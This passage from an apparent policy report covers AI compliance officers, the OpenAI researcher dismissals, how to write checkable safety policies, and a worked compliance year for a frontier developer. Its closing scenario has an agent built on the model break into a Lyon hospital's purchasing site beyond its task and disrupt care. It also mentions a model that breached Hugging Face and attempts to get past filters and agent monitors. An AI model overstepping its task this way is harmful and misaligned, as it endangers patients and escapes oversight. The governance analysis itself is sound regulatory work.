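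Paying the officer only in cash would fix this, but the company would have to offer a lot of it, and some good candidates would still refuse. A more realistic arrangement is a fixed grant of shares that the officer can sell only on a schedule set years ahead, which makes any single launch matter less to the officer. The officer would still have an interest in the company doing well, as with any form of share pay.

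Anthropic recognises the problem at the level above the officer. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust as "financially disinterested". A co-founder who serves as Responsible Scaling Officer could hardly fit that description.

### Who can dismiss the officer

The best starting point is the American rule for investment funds, under which only the board can remove the compliance officer. A rule for AI companies should require a majority of the independent directors to approve any removal, after hearing from the officer and seeing the company's reasons in writing. It should also cover pay cuts, transfers and the loss of the officer's staff, since an executive who can't dismiss an officer can still leave them with nothing to do. A fixed term, such as three years, adds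 some security, but the officer may become cautious as renewal approaches.

Anthropic shows why the law must define "independent". The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company organised by the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters once the shares are on sale. The president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on it. The directors elected by the trust are the obvious choice to protect the officer. But Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which don't require such companies to have a majority of independent directors, so lawmakers can't assume that the exchange already ensures an independent board.

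The governance section of Anthropic's policy has no rule about the officer's pay or dismissal. Anthropic could apparently replace the officer without changing the policy, though abolishing the post would require a change that the board must approve after consulting the trust. The policy that creates the post is also voluntary. When Anthropic announced its separate framework for California's law, it did not list the officer among the subjects covered, so a state inspector may have nothing to enforce if the post falls vacant.

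### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The three then published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. On October 9 OpenAI responded that an investigation had found a "breach of trust" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not explain what the three had done.

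In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports both the company's account and the researchers', which differs. Korbak said the reason he heard for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared.

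The protections described so far would not have covered these researchers, because none of them was the compliance officer. This is a serious gap because the officer depends on researchers like these for information. Protecting the officer does little good if the company can dismiss the people who report problems to the officer.

Extending the GDPR's protection to safety staff, so that a company could not dismiss them for doing their jobs, might not have settled the dispute either. OpenAI would say it dismissed Korbak for mishandling information, and Korbak would say that sharing it was the job. Germany's stricter rule would have helped more, because OpenAI would have had to prove a serious breach in court, and so explain what the breach was.

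Whistleblower laws have a different limit, because they protect only people who speak to particular recipients. California's SB 53 covers safety staff who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger, and METR is not among those recipients. The EU code says that a healthy risk culture may include not retaliating against people who publish information about systemic risks or take it to the authorities. This is only an example in the code, and its wording also seems to exclude a private conversation with an evaluator.

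The most useful protection would probably have been a page of written permissions. When a company brings in an outside evaluator, it can state which employees may talk to the evaluator, what they may share, and who will answer within a day if they are unsure. Such a document would have made Korbak's dismissal hard to defend if he had followed it, and let OpenAI cite the rule he broke if he hadn't. In a similar arrangement for a related problem, Anthropic's staff have been able since early 2026 to ask informally whether something might breach its safety policy, without filing a report.

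A company must still be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, because details of its models or security could help an attacker. But it could have the compliance officer and a board committee review the evidence before it dismisses anyone on a safety team. The review would take a few days and might reassure the people who stay, and it would not protect anyone who had leaked secrets. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. That seems likely whichever account is true, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't know what is safe to say.

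### David Robinson's resignation

Rules about dismissal do not help people who leave by choice. David Robinson led the work on the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, and he blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. He told Simon much the same a week later in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

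Robinson argued mainly against OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, looking for problems and then fixing them. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures, and that TechCrunch reported no connection between the resignation and the three dismissals.

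Robinson is only one witness, but he was probably as well placed as almost anyone to see how the company's safety documents were produced. If he is right, a compliance officer at OpenAI could have an ideal contract and still spend each week trying to keep up with the next launch. The officer would need more time, and only a hold or a policy that sets a minimum period between the final test and the release can provide it.

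A law can at least help the regulator find out why a compliance officer resigned. When an auditor resigns from a listed American company, the company must disclose any recent disagreements between them. An AI law could require a company to tell the regulator within a few days that its officer has left, and let the officer send a separate account. The officer must also be free to write that account. Anthropic promises not to stop former employees from raising safety concerns through non-disparagement agreements, which are contracts in which people agree not to criticise the company. Every developer could make the same promise at no cost.

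### Small providers

A small provider might give the job to somebody part-time, share an officer with other companies, or hire one from outside.

A part-time officer from inside the company is usually the best of these. The finance director or general counsel could spend a day a week on the role, and more before a launch. They know the people involved and don't run research or products. They may not understand the tests, so the company should pay an outside specialist to review them before each release. The company also has to reduce the officer's other work, because a finance director who still has five days of finance work a week will have little time for the role.

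If four companies shared an officer who costs $400,000 a year, each would pay $100,000. EU data protection law already lets companies in the same group share a data protection officer. Sharing among competitors is much harder, because the officer would learn each company's secrets and might have to handle two launches in the same week. Sharing would work best for companies with a common owner, or for those that adapt models for unrelated industries.

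An outside consultant brings experience that a small company can't afford to employ, and may find it easier to deliver bad news. But a consultant also hears things late and has a reason to keep the client happy. The contract should therefore give the consultant direct access to test results and a place in launch meetings, and allow only the board to end it early.

A small company with an outside or shared officer would probably not qualify for the code's presumption, because even the easier version requires an executive responsible for monitoring. The company with $80 million in revenue could assign that responsibility to its finance director and hire a consultant to do most of the technical checking.

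### Signs of a weak appointment

An inspector could find most of these signs in a day by reading the officer's contract and calendar and holding a few interviews. Any one sign may have an innocent explanation.

- The company appointed the officer after it had announced the launch date.
- The officer first saw the test results in the slides for the launch meeting.
- The head of product writes the officer's performance review, or comments on it before the board does.
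- The officer needs another executive's permission to rerun a test.
- The post has had an "acting" holder for more than three months.
- The last two officers left within a year, and the board never asked them why.
- Engineers on the product team can't name the officer.
- The officer's staff have other jobs to do in the weeks before a launch.
- The officer has never put an objection in writing. At a careful company there may have been nothing to object to, so the inspector should ask what the officer last changed. An officer who has been in the post for a year and can't think of anything is probably there for show.

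## Writing a safety policy that can be checked

A compliance officer can enforce only what the safety policy requires, and outsiders depend even more on its wording. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025) notes that California's law binds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify them. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A journalist or an engineer can recognise a breach only if the company's commitments are specific.

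### One clause written three ways

Suppose the company in the weapons filter example is drafting its rule on testing. Its lawyers propose this:

> We will carry out appropriate testing of our safeguards before releasing a model.

Under a clause that requires "appropriate" testing, an auditor could find a breach only if the company had done no testing, or so little that nobody could defend it. If the auditor thinks the testing was inadequate and the company thinks it was appropriate, the clause gives no way to decide between them.

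The safeguards team proposes something longer:

> The safeguards team will run the BioRequest test on at least 1,000 requests that the product team has not seen, and will finish at least five working days before any public release. The company will not release the model unless the filters block at least 99% of the requests on the first run. The head of product will sign the result, and the compliance officer will receive it the same day. The company may replace the test if it first runs both tests on the same model and the officer confirms in writing that the new one is at least as hard.

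The auditor can now ask for the log of every run, the score, the two dates, the signature and the message to the officer, and check that each exists and matches the clause. The auditor could still think 99% is too low, but that is a criticism of the policy, which the company might have followed perfectly.

Using 1,000 requests instead of 100 also cuts the chance that a filter blocking only 96% will pass by luck, from about 9% to less than one in a million. But a filter that really blocks exactly 99% would pass only about 58% of the time, so a company that wants to be confident of passing needs one that blocks about 99.5%. The clause therefore includes a small safety margin. The EU code also requires a safety margin when companies decide whether a risk is acceptable.

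An engineer who distrusts the lawyers proposes a third version:

> Before any public release, the safeguards team will run only version 2.1 of the BioRequest test, using its 100 published requests in their published order.

This is the easiest of the three to audit, but also the worst. Within a few months, the published requests will probably be in training data and someone will have written a harder test. A company would then have to keep running the useless test to pass its audit, because switching to the harder one would breach the policy.

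Anthropic has had this problem with its own policy, early versions of which specified details such as how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced these details with more general requirements in October 2024 because new research can make specific methods outdated. That was a fair reason to drop the details, but a replacement rule like the one in the second clause would have let Anthropic update its methods and still left something to check.

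### Models and risks

An outsider should be able to tell which of a company's models the policy covers. Otherwise the company can argue after a bad result that a rule in the policy never applied, as xAI did with its coding model. The EU code's definition of "model" would prevent most of these disputes. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the term generally includes the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use.

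OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, takes its scope from the definitions in California and EU law. These depend largely on the computing power used in training, which companies often keep secret, so a policy that relies on them should come with a list of the models it covers.

OpenAI's framework addresses all four risks that the EU code specifies: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and mass manipulation. When Anthropic introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it listed the first three and sabotage by AI. It didn't list manipulation, which California's law doesn't cover either.

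Anthropic's voluntary policy covers different risks from the legal one. It sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, but none for cyberattacks. The voluntary policy is therefore not simply a stricter version of the legal one, and anyone who reads only one will miss part of what Anthropic has promised.

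Other developers' policies also vary in the risks they cover. In December 2025 METR recorded that Meta's policy covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's also covered manipulation, misalignment and automated AI research. Some companies have since updated their policies.

### The levels that trigger action

Most policies describe levels of dangerous ability. In OpenAI's legal framework, a model reaches the second of three tiers for weapons if it gives novices "meaningful" help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year is good drafting because if OpenAI compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, a dangerous model would look harmless once a similar one had been released. Anthropic uses 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on new weapons. It also explains in footnotes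 that a "well-resourced" team might have millions of dollars and that the scarce experts it would otherwise need might number in the hundreds.

"Meaningful" is still a matter of opinion, and companies can't safely settle it by letting novices try to build a weapon, so they use substitute tests. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a tier, but makes the final decision by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Some judgment is unavoidable, since a model can score well because it saw the answers in training. But a company could also use that discretion to explain away any score it disliked.

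A better clause would still allow judgment, but a model that reached the score would by default count as having reached the tier, unless a named executive signed a reason for deciding otherwise before the release. The auditor could then read the reason and check that the company had set the score before running the test. OpenAI has sometimes been more cautious, treating a model as having crossed a threshold because the company could not rule that out.

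A threshold can be hard to check even if it contains numbers. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if, among other conditions, AI progress doubles in speed. In Anthropic's example, progress that would normally produce a ninefold gain in a year produces an 81-fold gain instead. To check this, someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help and judge whether AI plausibly caused much of the increase. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

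OpenAI publishes no tiers for manipulation and calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". The EU code requires measurable tiers for both. OpenAI's published framework summarizes the one it must give the AI Office, so the full text may contain the measurable tiers. An EU inspector should look for those tiers first.

### Tests and safeguards

The EU code requires a company's framework to set and justify when the company will run lighter tests between full assessments, such as on a set date, after a certain amount of training or when the model becomes available to more users. OpenAI writes in the public version of its framework that it "may from time to time" run such tests, which doesn't commit it to running any. Anyone can check whether Anthropic keeps its promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with a cut-off date for its contents no more than 30 days before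 publication.

The policy should then state what the company must do at each level. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, requires "robust and effective safeguards" before the release of a model that reaches the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. For biological threats, the top two tiers of OpenAI's legal framework repeat the descriptions of those levels almost word for word. But the legal framework requires no particular safeguards at either tier. OpenAI promises only to adapt its safeguards "as appropriate" and to withhold any model whose remaining risk is above the level OpenAI itself sets as acceptable.

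Anthropic has found a good way to be specific without being rigid. For models that could help make known weapons, it promises filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which it built to block requests for that kind of help. An auditor could check this by attacking the old and new filters in the same way and comparing the results, and Anthropic can improve its filters without breaching the promise.

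Anthropic no longer lists controls for more dangerous future models, and it recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that such models are safe. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. An auditor could confirm that an argument exists, but would need an independent expert to judge whether it is strong.

### Security of model weights

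Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters, so a policy has to cover theft as well as misuse.

The EU code requires a company to state a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to keep out, because a list of locks and passwords doesn't commit it to stopping anyone in particular. The code is unusually precise about one such group, which it defines as roughly ten experienced professionals with good equipment but no inside access, who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A company could test its security by hiring a team of that size, with that budget, to try to break in.

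OpenAI's public framework lists many sensible security measures, including encryption, approval by more than one person and outside security tests, but does not specify how capable an attacker they should stop. OpenAI also promises "27/7/365" incident response, presumably a typo. A company that can be fined for breaching its safety policy should have it proofread.

### Use inside the company

The model that breached Hugging Face had not been released, so a policy that begins at release would not have covered it. OpenAI's legal framework covers models it uses internally only "in some cases", and only for the risk that they get around oversight. The Hugging Face breach seems to fit that description, but OpenAI decides which cases count.

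Anthropic's policy covers an internal model if the company determines that it poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models did. This also depends on the company's judgment, but the policy always covers internal models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An inspector can ask which models are doing that kind of work. If Anthropic finds that an internal model's risks go well beyond those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

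ARI would avoid the problem by applying the same duties to internal and external use. A company may reasonably object that its researchers need to run an unfinished model before they can test it. The policy could allow that in an isolated system with a limited number of users, and require full tests before the model gets access to the internet or the company's code.

### Decisions and exceptions

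In July 2026, expert graders for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the major developers' updated frameworks sometimes lacked clear decision authority. OpenAI's legal framework, for example, makes one OpenAI company responsible for compliance in the United States and another in the EU, and leaves the details of who approves a release to an appendix of the voluntary framework. It mentions that OpenAI has a Chief Compliance Officer, but the officer's only stated role is as one of several people who may propose changes to the framework.

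A checkable policy would give the job title of the person who makes each decision and identify a deputy for when that person is away. It would also specify what happens if two people who must agree on a decision disagree.

The policy also needs a procedure for exceptions, because sooner or later a rule will produce a foolish result. If the filters block 98% of dangerous requests and a public health agency urgently needs the model during an outbreak, the company might let 50 vetted scientists use it for 60 days. Each exception should apply to one model and one rule, and have a written reason and an expiry date. Someone other than the person requesting it should approve it, and the board and the compliance officer should receive a copy.

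If a policy includes a procedure for granting exceptions, an auditor can count how often the company uses it. If the company made an exception for one launch in ten, the rule is probably working, but if it made exceptions for nine, the rule no longer constrains launches. The procedure also needs limits, because California's law requires a company to comply with its own framework, and a company that uses an exception its framework allows has arguably complied.

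Anthropic promises to disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in its last Risk Report. These disclosures are a useful record, but they come after the departure. Anthropic has no separate procedure for approving a departure beforehand, apart from the Responsible Scaling Officer's general power to interpret the policy.

### Changing the policy

An auditor has to know which text was in force on the day of a decision. Under the EU code, every update must have a version number, a date, and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. In its yearly assessment, the company must record any breaches and consider whether the framework suits its models and the ways it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. It must also make a plan if further breaches are likely. A serious incident or near miss can require an early assessment, even if it involved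 another company's similar model.

Anthropic and OpenAI handle changes differently:

| | Anthropic's voluntary policy | OpenAI's legal framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Any of several executives or the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who approves it | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The legal department runs the process; two boards or their committees see material changes "for oversight" |
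| When the public sees it | On or before the day it takes effect | Within 30 days of a material update |
| What the public gets | The new text, a changelog and a marked-up comparison with the old one | A changelog with reasons for material changes |

Anthropic's procedure is better on every row, although Anthropic's is the document that no law requires. OpenAI's framework doesn't require its boards to approve changes, though they may well object to one they dislike. Someone at the company also decides which changes are material enough to show them.

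A changelog can still mislead if the company writes it as a summary. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic's version history did not highlight that the company had dropped its promise to define the next level of tests in advance. Readers could find the change only in a marked-up PDF linked from the page. The current changelog explains the change, but under the heading "Iterative Commitment", where most people would not look for a dropped promise. A simple remedy is to require companies to list separately every commitment that a new version removes or weakens.

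Anthropic handled a smaller change well in July 2026. It had promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and changed the promise to cover at least 200 employees. The changelog gives the old and new rules and the reason for the change, which is that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

### Loosening a rule just before a release

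Suppose the company gets the result of 96 on Tuesday. On Wednesday it lowers the required figure from 99 to 95, and on Thursday it releases the model. California gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the public might learn of the change four weeks after the launch. Under the EU code, the company must send the new text to the AI Office within five business days of approval, in this case by the following Wednesday.

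The code also requires a company to have an approved framework two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but it is unclear whether updating the framework restarts the two weeks. The company would argue that it already had an approved framework. The AI Office could reply that the code should be interpreted in light of its purpose, and that a rule serves no purpose if the company changes it the day after a failed test.

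Lawmakers could let companies tighten a rule at once but make them wait to loosen it. A looser rule would apply only to models whose final tests begin at least 30 days after the company publishes the change. The rule in force when final testing began would govern the release. Under such a law, Anthropic, which narrowed its security standard in May 2025, would have had to wait before benefiting from the change.

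If a company thinks 99 was a mistake and doesn't want to delay a model it believes is safe for a month, it can use the exceptions procedure. It can ask for a one-off exception for that model, with a signed reason, and change the rule for later models at the normal pace. Sometimes a revision will make one test stricter and another easier, so it will be hard to tell whether it loosens the policy. The compliance officer should decide, and treat doubtful cases as loosening.

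### Why companies keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary policy and a separate document for legal duties, partly because the laws define terms differently from the voluntary policies. California's law counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as catastrophic, while Anthropic's voluntary policy uses the word for the very worst harms, such as threats to human existence. OpenAI's voluntary framework does not depend on the laws' computing thresholds.

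| Document | Status | Risks covered | What follows when a model reaches a dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | For known weapons, filters at least as robust as its first ones; for later levels, company plans and stronger recommendations for the industry |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Legal | Weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control | An approach to safeguards, with no binding protections attached to the levels, according to Gallagher |
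| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Voluntary | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Legal | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | "Appropriate" safeguards, and no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |

Having separate legal and voluntary documents weakens both. A regulator can enforce the legal one, but the company has good reason to write it cautiously, and at OpenAI the legal department oversees its revision. The voluntary one can be ambitious because the company won't be fined for breaking a promise, but for the same reason the company can withdraw the promise.

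When Anthropic endorsed California's bill in 2025, it described its Responsible Scaling Policy as the kind of practice the bill would formalise, and wrote that developers would have to keep their frameworks' commitments or "face monetary penalties". That December, it added that the law ensured companies could not quietly abandon such commitments. But Anthropic put its own legal commitments in a new framework and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later, it withdrew the voluntary policy's central promise. It did so openly and gave its reasons, but the law did not prevent the withdrawal.

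The best-drafted promise from either company may be one of the least binding. One goal archived in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build an internal method of finding ways past its weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders who look for such flaws in return for rewards. Anthropic set a deadline of January 1, 2027, said it would judge success in a report comparing the two sets of findings, and described its confidence beforehand as "moderate". A lawyer would probably have deleted all of these details from a legal document. Anthropic used programmes that ran between April and September 2026 for the comparison, and completed the goal in October.

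A company can reduce the damage by explaining how the two documents relate. If the legal policy refers to an appendix of the voluntary one, as OpenAI's does, it should state whether the appendix is binding. The company could also publish a table of its voluntary commitments that marks which ones the legal policy includes. An inspector has good reason to ask for this table because some of the gaps would embarrass the company.

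### Minimum content set by law

If every breach of a safety policy risks a fine, companies have an incentive to promise little. Suppose a careful company makes 40 checkable promises and has a 2% chance of breaking each one in a year. If the breaches are independent, it has about a 55% chance of breaking at least one promise. A competitor with three vague promises has almost no chance of breaking any. The careful company's lawyers would be right to recommend fewer promises, even though the company may be much safer than its competitor.

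A law can remove much of this advantage by requiring both companies to make the same basic promises. ARI would require every framework to cover five areas: weapons (including explosives), cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation, and autonomy (including loss of control). The regulator could add areas but not remove these. Each framework would also have to include the conditions for stopping development or release. The company would have to halt during any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate. That rule seems too strict unless somebody has to resolve disputes quickly, since almost any safeguard can be disputed.

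Those who favour more flexibility can point out that companies know more about their models than the government does. California's law relies on companies to design their own practices and on the government to verify them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California has to make in implementing the law. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical, concluding that the law provides "disclosure of intent" when catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance.

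Lawmakers could also regulate the form of the promises and let companies choose most of the numbers. For each risk, the policy would have to name a test, a result that triggers action, a deadline, the action itself and the person responsible. The regulator would not need to know whether 99% was the right figure, but once every company had to publish its figure, the regulator could ask why one required 99% and another 90%. A company could still choose a figure too low to mean anything, so the regulator would need the power to reject a policy as inadequate.

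Smaller companies can start from a sample framework that METR (2025) based mainly on the EU code and that anyone may copy. It contains example wording and placeholders, and METR warns that it may not fully meet the code. The company with $80 million in revenue could use it to save several weeks of drafting. An inspector who recognises the wording should concentrate on how the company filled in the placeholders.

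### Redacting the published version

California lets a company redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53 — Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers*, the company must describe the nature of each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years. EU signatories can remove sensitive commercial information from the public summary, along with anything that would undermine their safeguards.

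A company has good reason to hide the 1,000 test requests, which would help anyone trying to get past the filters, and perhaps how the filters work. It has much less reason to hide the threshold, the deadline or the job title of the person who decides. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that the filters must block at least 99% of requests, but if the company redacts that figure, outsiders can't tell whether blocking 96% was a breach.

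Anthropic's procedure for redacting its Risk Reports would also work well for safety policies. Anthropic discloses every redaction and tries to explain each one briefly. Outside experts who review a report see almost all of it and comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic must arrange such a review if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review, which may be private.

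A company can also avoid redactions by moving the detail into another document. For example, OpenAI's legal framework refers to a separate incident response plan, which contains the procedures for judging an incident's severity and deciding whom to notify. The plan may be sound, and staff need an operational document they can change quickly. But nothing in the framework marks the missing detail as a redaction would, and California's redaction rules apply only to what a company removes from its framework. An inspector should therefore ask for every document the policy mentions, in the version that was in force at the time.

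## The officer's work from training run to incident report

The larger example company has $2 billion in revenue and a model trained with 3×10^26 operations. Suppose it has signed the EU code and trains a new model of the same size in 2028, when all three states' framework duties will apply. The officer's year might look like this.

| When | What the officer does | What the officer signs | Who receives it |
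|---|---|---|---|
| January, start of training | Fixes the tests and the scores that trigger action | A dated list of tests, scores and responsible executives | The accountable executives |
| February to May, interim tests | Compares each result with the policy the day it arrives | A short note on each result | The heads of research and product |
| June, release decision | Advises whether the launch would follow the policy | The written advice | The chief executive and a board committee |
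| June, publication | Checks the reports against the test logs | A statement that the figures match | The AI Office gets the Model Report; the public gets a shorter one |
| Every quarter | Summarises the risks from the company's own use of its models | The summary | California, New York and Illinois |
| Every month | Follows up anonymous concerns | A reply on each open case | The person who raised it |
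| October, staff training | Runs exercises and explains how to report a concern | The attendance record | The company's files |
| November, policy review | Lists breaches and proposes changes | The yearly assessment | The board |
| December, six-month update | Checks whether the Model Report is still accurate | The updated figures | The AI Office |

At the start of training, the company must tell the Commission that the model will pass the EU threshold. According to the code's text as published by the Future of Life Institute, it then has four weeks to approve a framework that covers the model. The officer's list of scores matters more than either formality, because in January nobody has a reason to argue for an easier test without knowing how the model will do.

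The company has chosen to run short tests after every 5×10^25 operations, which gives six sets of interim results. One test counts how many of 100 practice computer networks the model can break into without human help. The policy requires stronger safeguards at 20, and the count rises from 3 in February to 17 in May. The officer should warn the head of product in May that the finished model may reach 20, while there is still time to build the safeguards. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, notes that the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. To meet that recommendation for a June 15 launch, outside testers would have to start by May 18.

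Staff will use the model long before customers do. California requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York and Illinois have similar rules, so one summary can serve all three. The word "any" weakens California's rule, because a company that assesses nothing has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a reporting duty tied to assessments with no minimum content gives companies a reason to skip them. The officer should list every model that staff used that quarter, including any the company did not assess.

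California also requires a large developer to let its risk staff raise concerns anonymously and to give whoever raised a concern monthly updates on it. Officers and directors see the concerns and responses every quarter, except for anyone accused in a concern. Illinois has similar rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The officer can keep an anonymous person informed with just a case number and a private web page. Suppose an engineer writes in April that the team skipped half of an interim test. The officer finds that the computers failed partway through, has the team run the test again, and posts the explanation. The officer should keep the record even though the cause was innocent, because a second complaint about the same team could suggest a pattern.

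Neither the code nor California's law requires a training course on the safety policy. California requires the company to tell risk staff about their reporting rights, either by a notice always on display or by a yearly letter that they acknowledge. An hour of training on a realistic case is probably more useful than a long presentation. For example, the officer could give engineers a test result just over a threshold and ask whom they would call.

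### Ten days before launch

On Monday, June 5, the finished model breaks into 22 of the 100 networks. If a model breaks into 20 or more, the policy restricts it to vetted customers until outside testers have tried to get past the software that monitors its agents (versions of the model that carry out tasks on their own). The company has built this software, but the testers need until the end of June. The head of product wants to launch to everyone on Thursday, June 15.

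The head of product has a reasonable argument, because the test is noisy. A model that breaks into 18% of such networks on average would still score 20 or more about a third of the time. The head of product asks for a second run with new networks.

The officer replies in writing on Tuesday that noise can lower a score as well as raise it, and that a model whose true rate is 22% would score below 20% more than a quarter of the time. A second run would also add another chance of passing by luck, and under the January list the first complete run counts. The officer advises the company either to wait for the outside testers or to launch on June 15 to vetted customers only.

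On Wednesday the head of product rejects both options, writing that competitors already sell models with similar abilities and that the testers can finish after the launch. That afternoon the officer sends both notes to the chief executive, without softening either, and copies the board's risk committee. On Thursday the chief executive chooses the limited launch and gives reasons. The file should record the decision, the reasons, and the head of product's continued disagreement.

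If the chief executive had sided with the head of product, the officer would have gone to the committee on Thursday, a week before the launch, and placed a hold on the launch if the post came with that power. The code would also have supported the officer's case, since a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. That determination would be hard to justify without the safeguards the signatory's own policy requires.

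Because of this result, the code also requires the company to write a higher tier before June 15 if the tier at 20 was the highest in its framework.

The reports are due even if the launch is limited. California counts making a model available to any outside party as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so the company must publish its report by June 15. The AI Office must also receive the Model Report by then. If it believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. Opening the model to everyone in July deliberately changes how people use it, so the officer should have the company complete a new assessment and update the Model Report first.

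### What goes in the release file

The file should make sense to someone who opens it in 2033 and has never met any of these people. It should contain:

- A single page at the front with the decision, its date, the person who made it and the version of the policy in force.
- The text of the rule, with any written interpretation of it and the date of that interpretation.
- The January list of tests and scores, and the officer's warning from May.
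- Every run of the test, including abandoned ones, with samples of what the model did. The Model Report itself must include at least five random samples from each relevant test.
- The officer's advice and the head of product's reply, in their own words. Minutes that record "a full discussion" are useless here.
- The chief executive's reasons, including why the company rejected the other options.
- The outside testers' report, added when it arrives.
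- The events that would make the company reconsider. The code requires the Model Report to describe foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. One might be that a customer's agent gets past the monitoring.

The date on which a provider records an interpretation of its safety policy can matter as much as the interpretation itself. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported that OpenAI said it had tried to clarify its framework's wording in the safety report it released with the model. OpenAI may have held that view for months, but an explanation published on launch day looks convenient even when it is honest. A note dated before the test results would have shown that OpenAI already held it.

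Signatories must keep their descriptions of tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, so it is simplest to keep the whole file that long.

### A hospital and several clocks

In September a medical supplier asks an agent built on the model to find out which hospitals buy from its competitors. The agent discovers a flaw in the purchasing website of a hospital in Lyon and breaks in on the night of Friday, September 8. It overloads a server that also handles laboratory results. The hospital postpones operations and sends ambulances elsewhere.

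At 9 a.m. on Saturday, the company's monitoring flags the agent, and the engineer on duty stops it without knowing which systems it has reached. At 2 p.m. the hospital calls, and its records match the company's. The company now has good reason to believe that its model caused the disruption, so the officer counts the reporting deadline from this point.

| Rule | Applies to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
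| California, New York and Illinois, 24 hours | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Sunday, September 10, 2 p.m. |
| EU code, 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Monday, September 11 |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | Any critical safety incident | Tuesday, September 12, 2 p.m. |
| EU code, 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach | Thursday, September 14 |
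| EU code, 10 days | A death | Tuesday, September 19 |
| EU code, 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | Sunday, September 24 |
| California, 15 days | Any critical safety incident | Sunday, September 24 |

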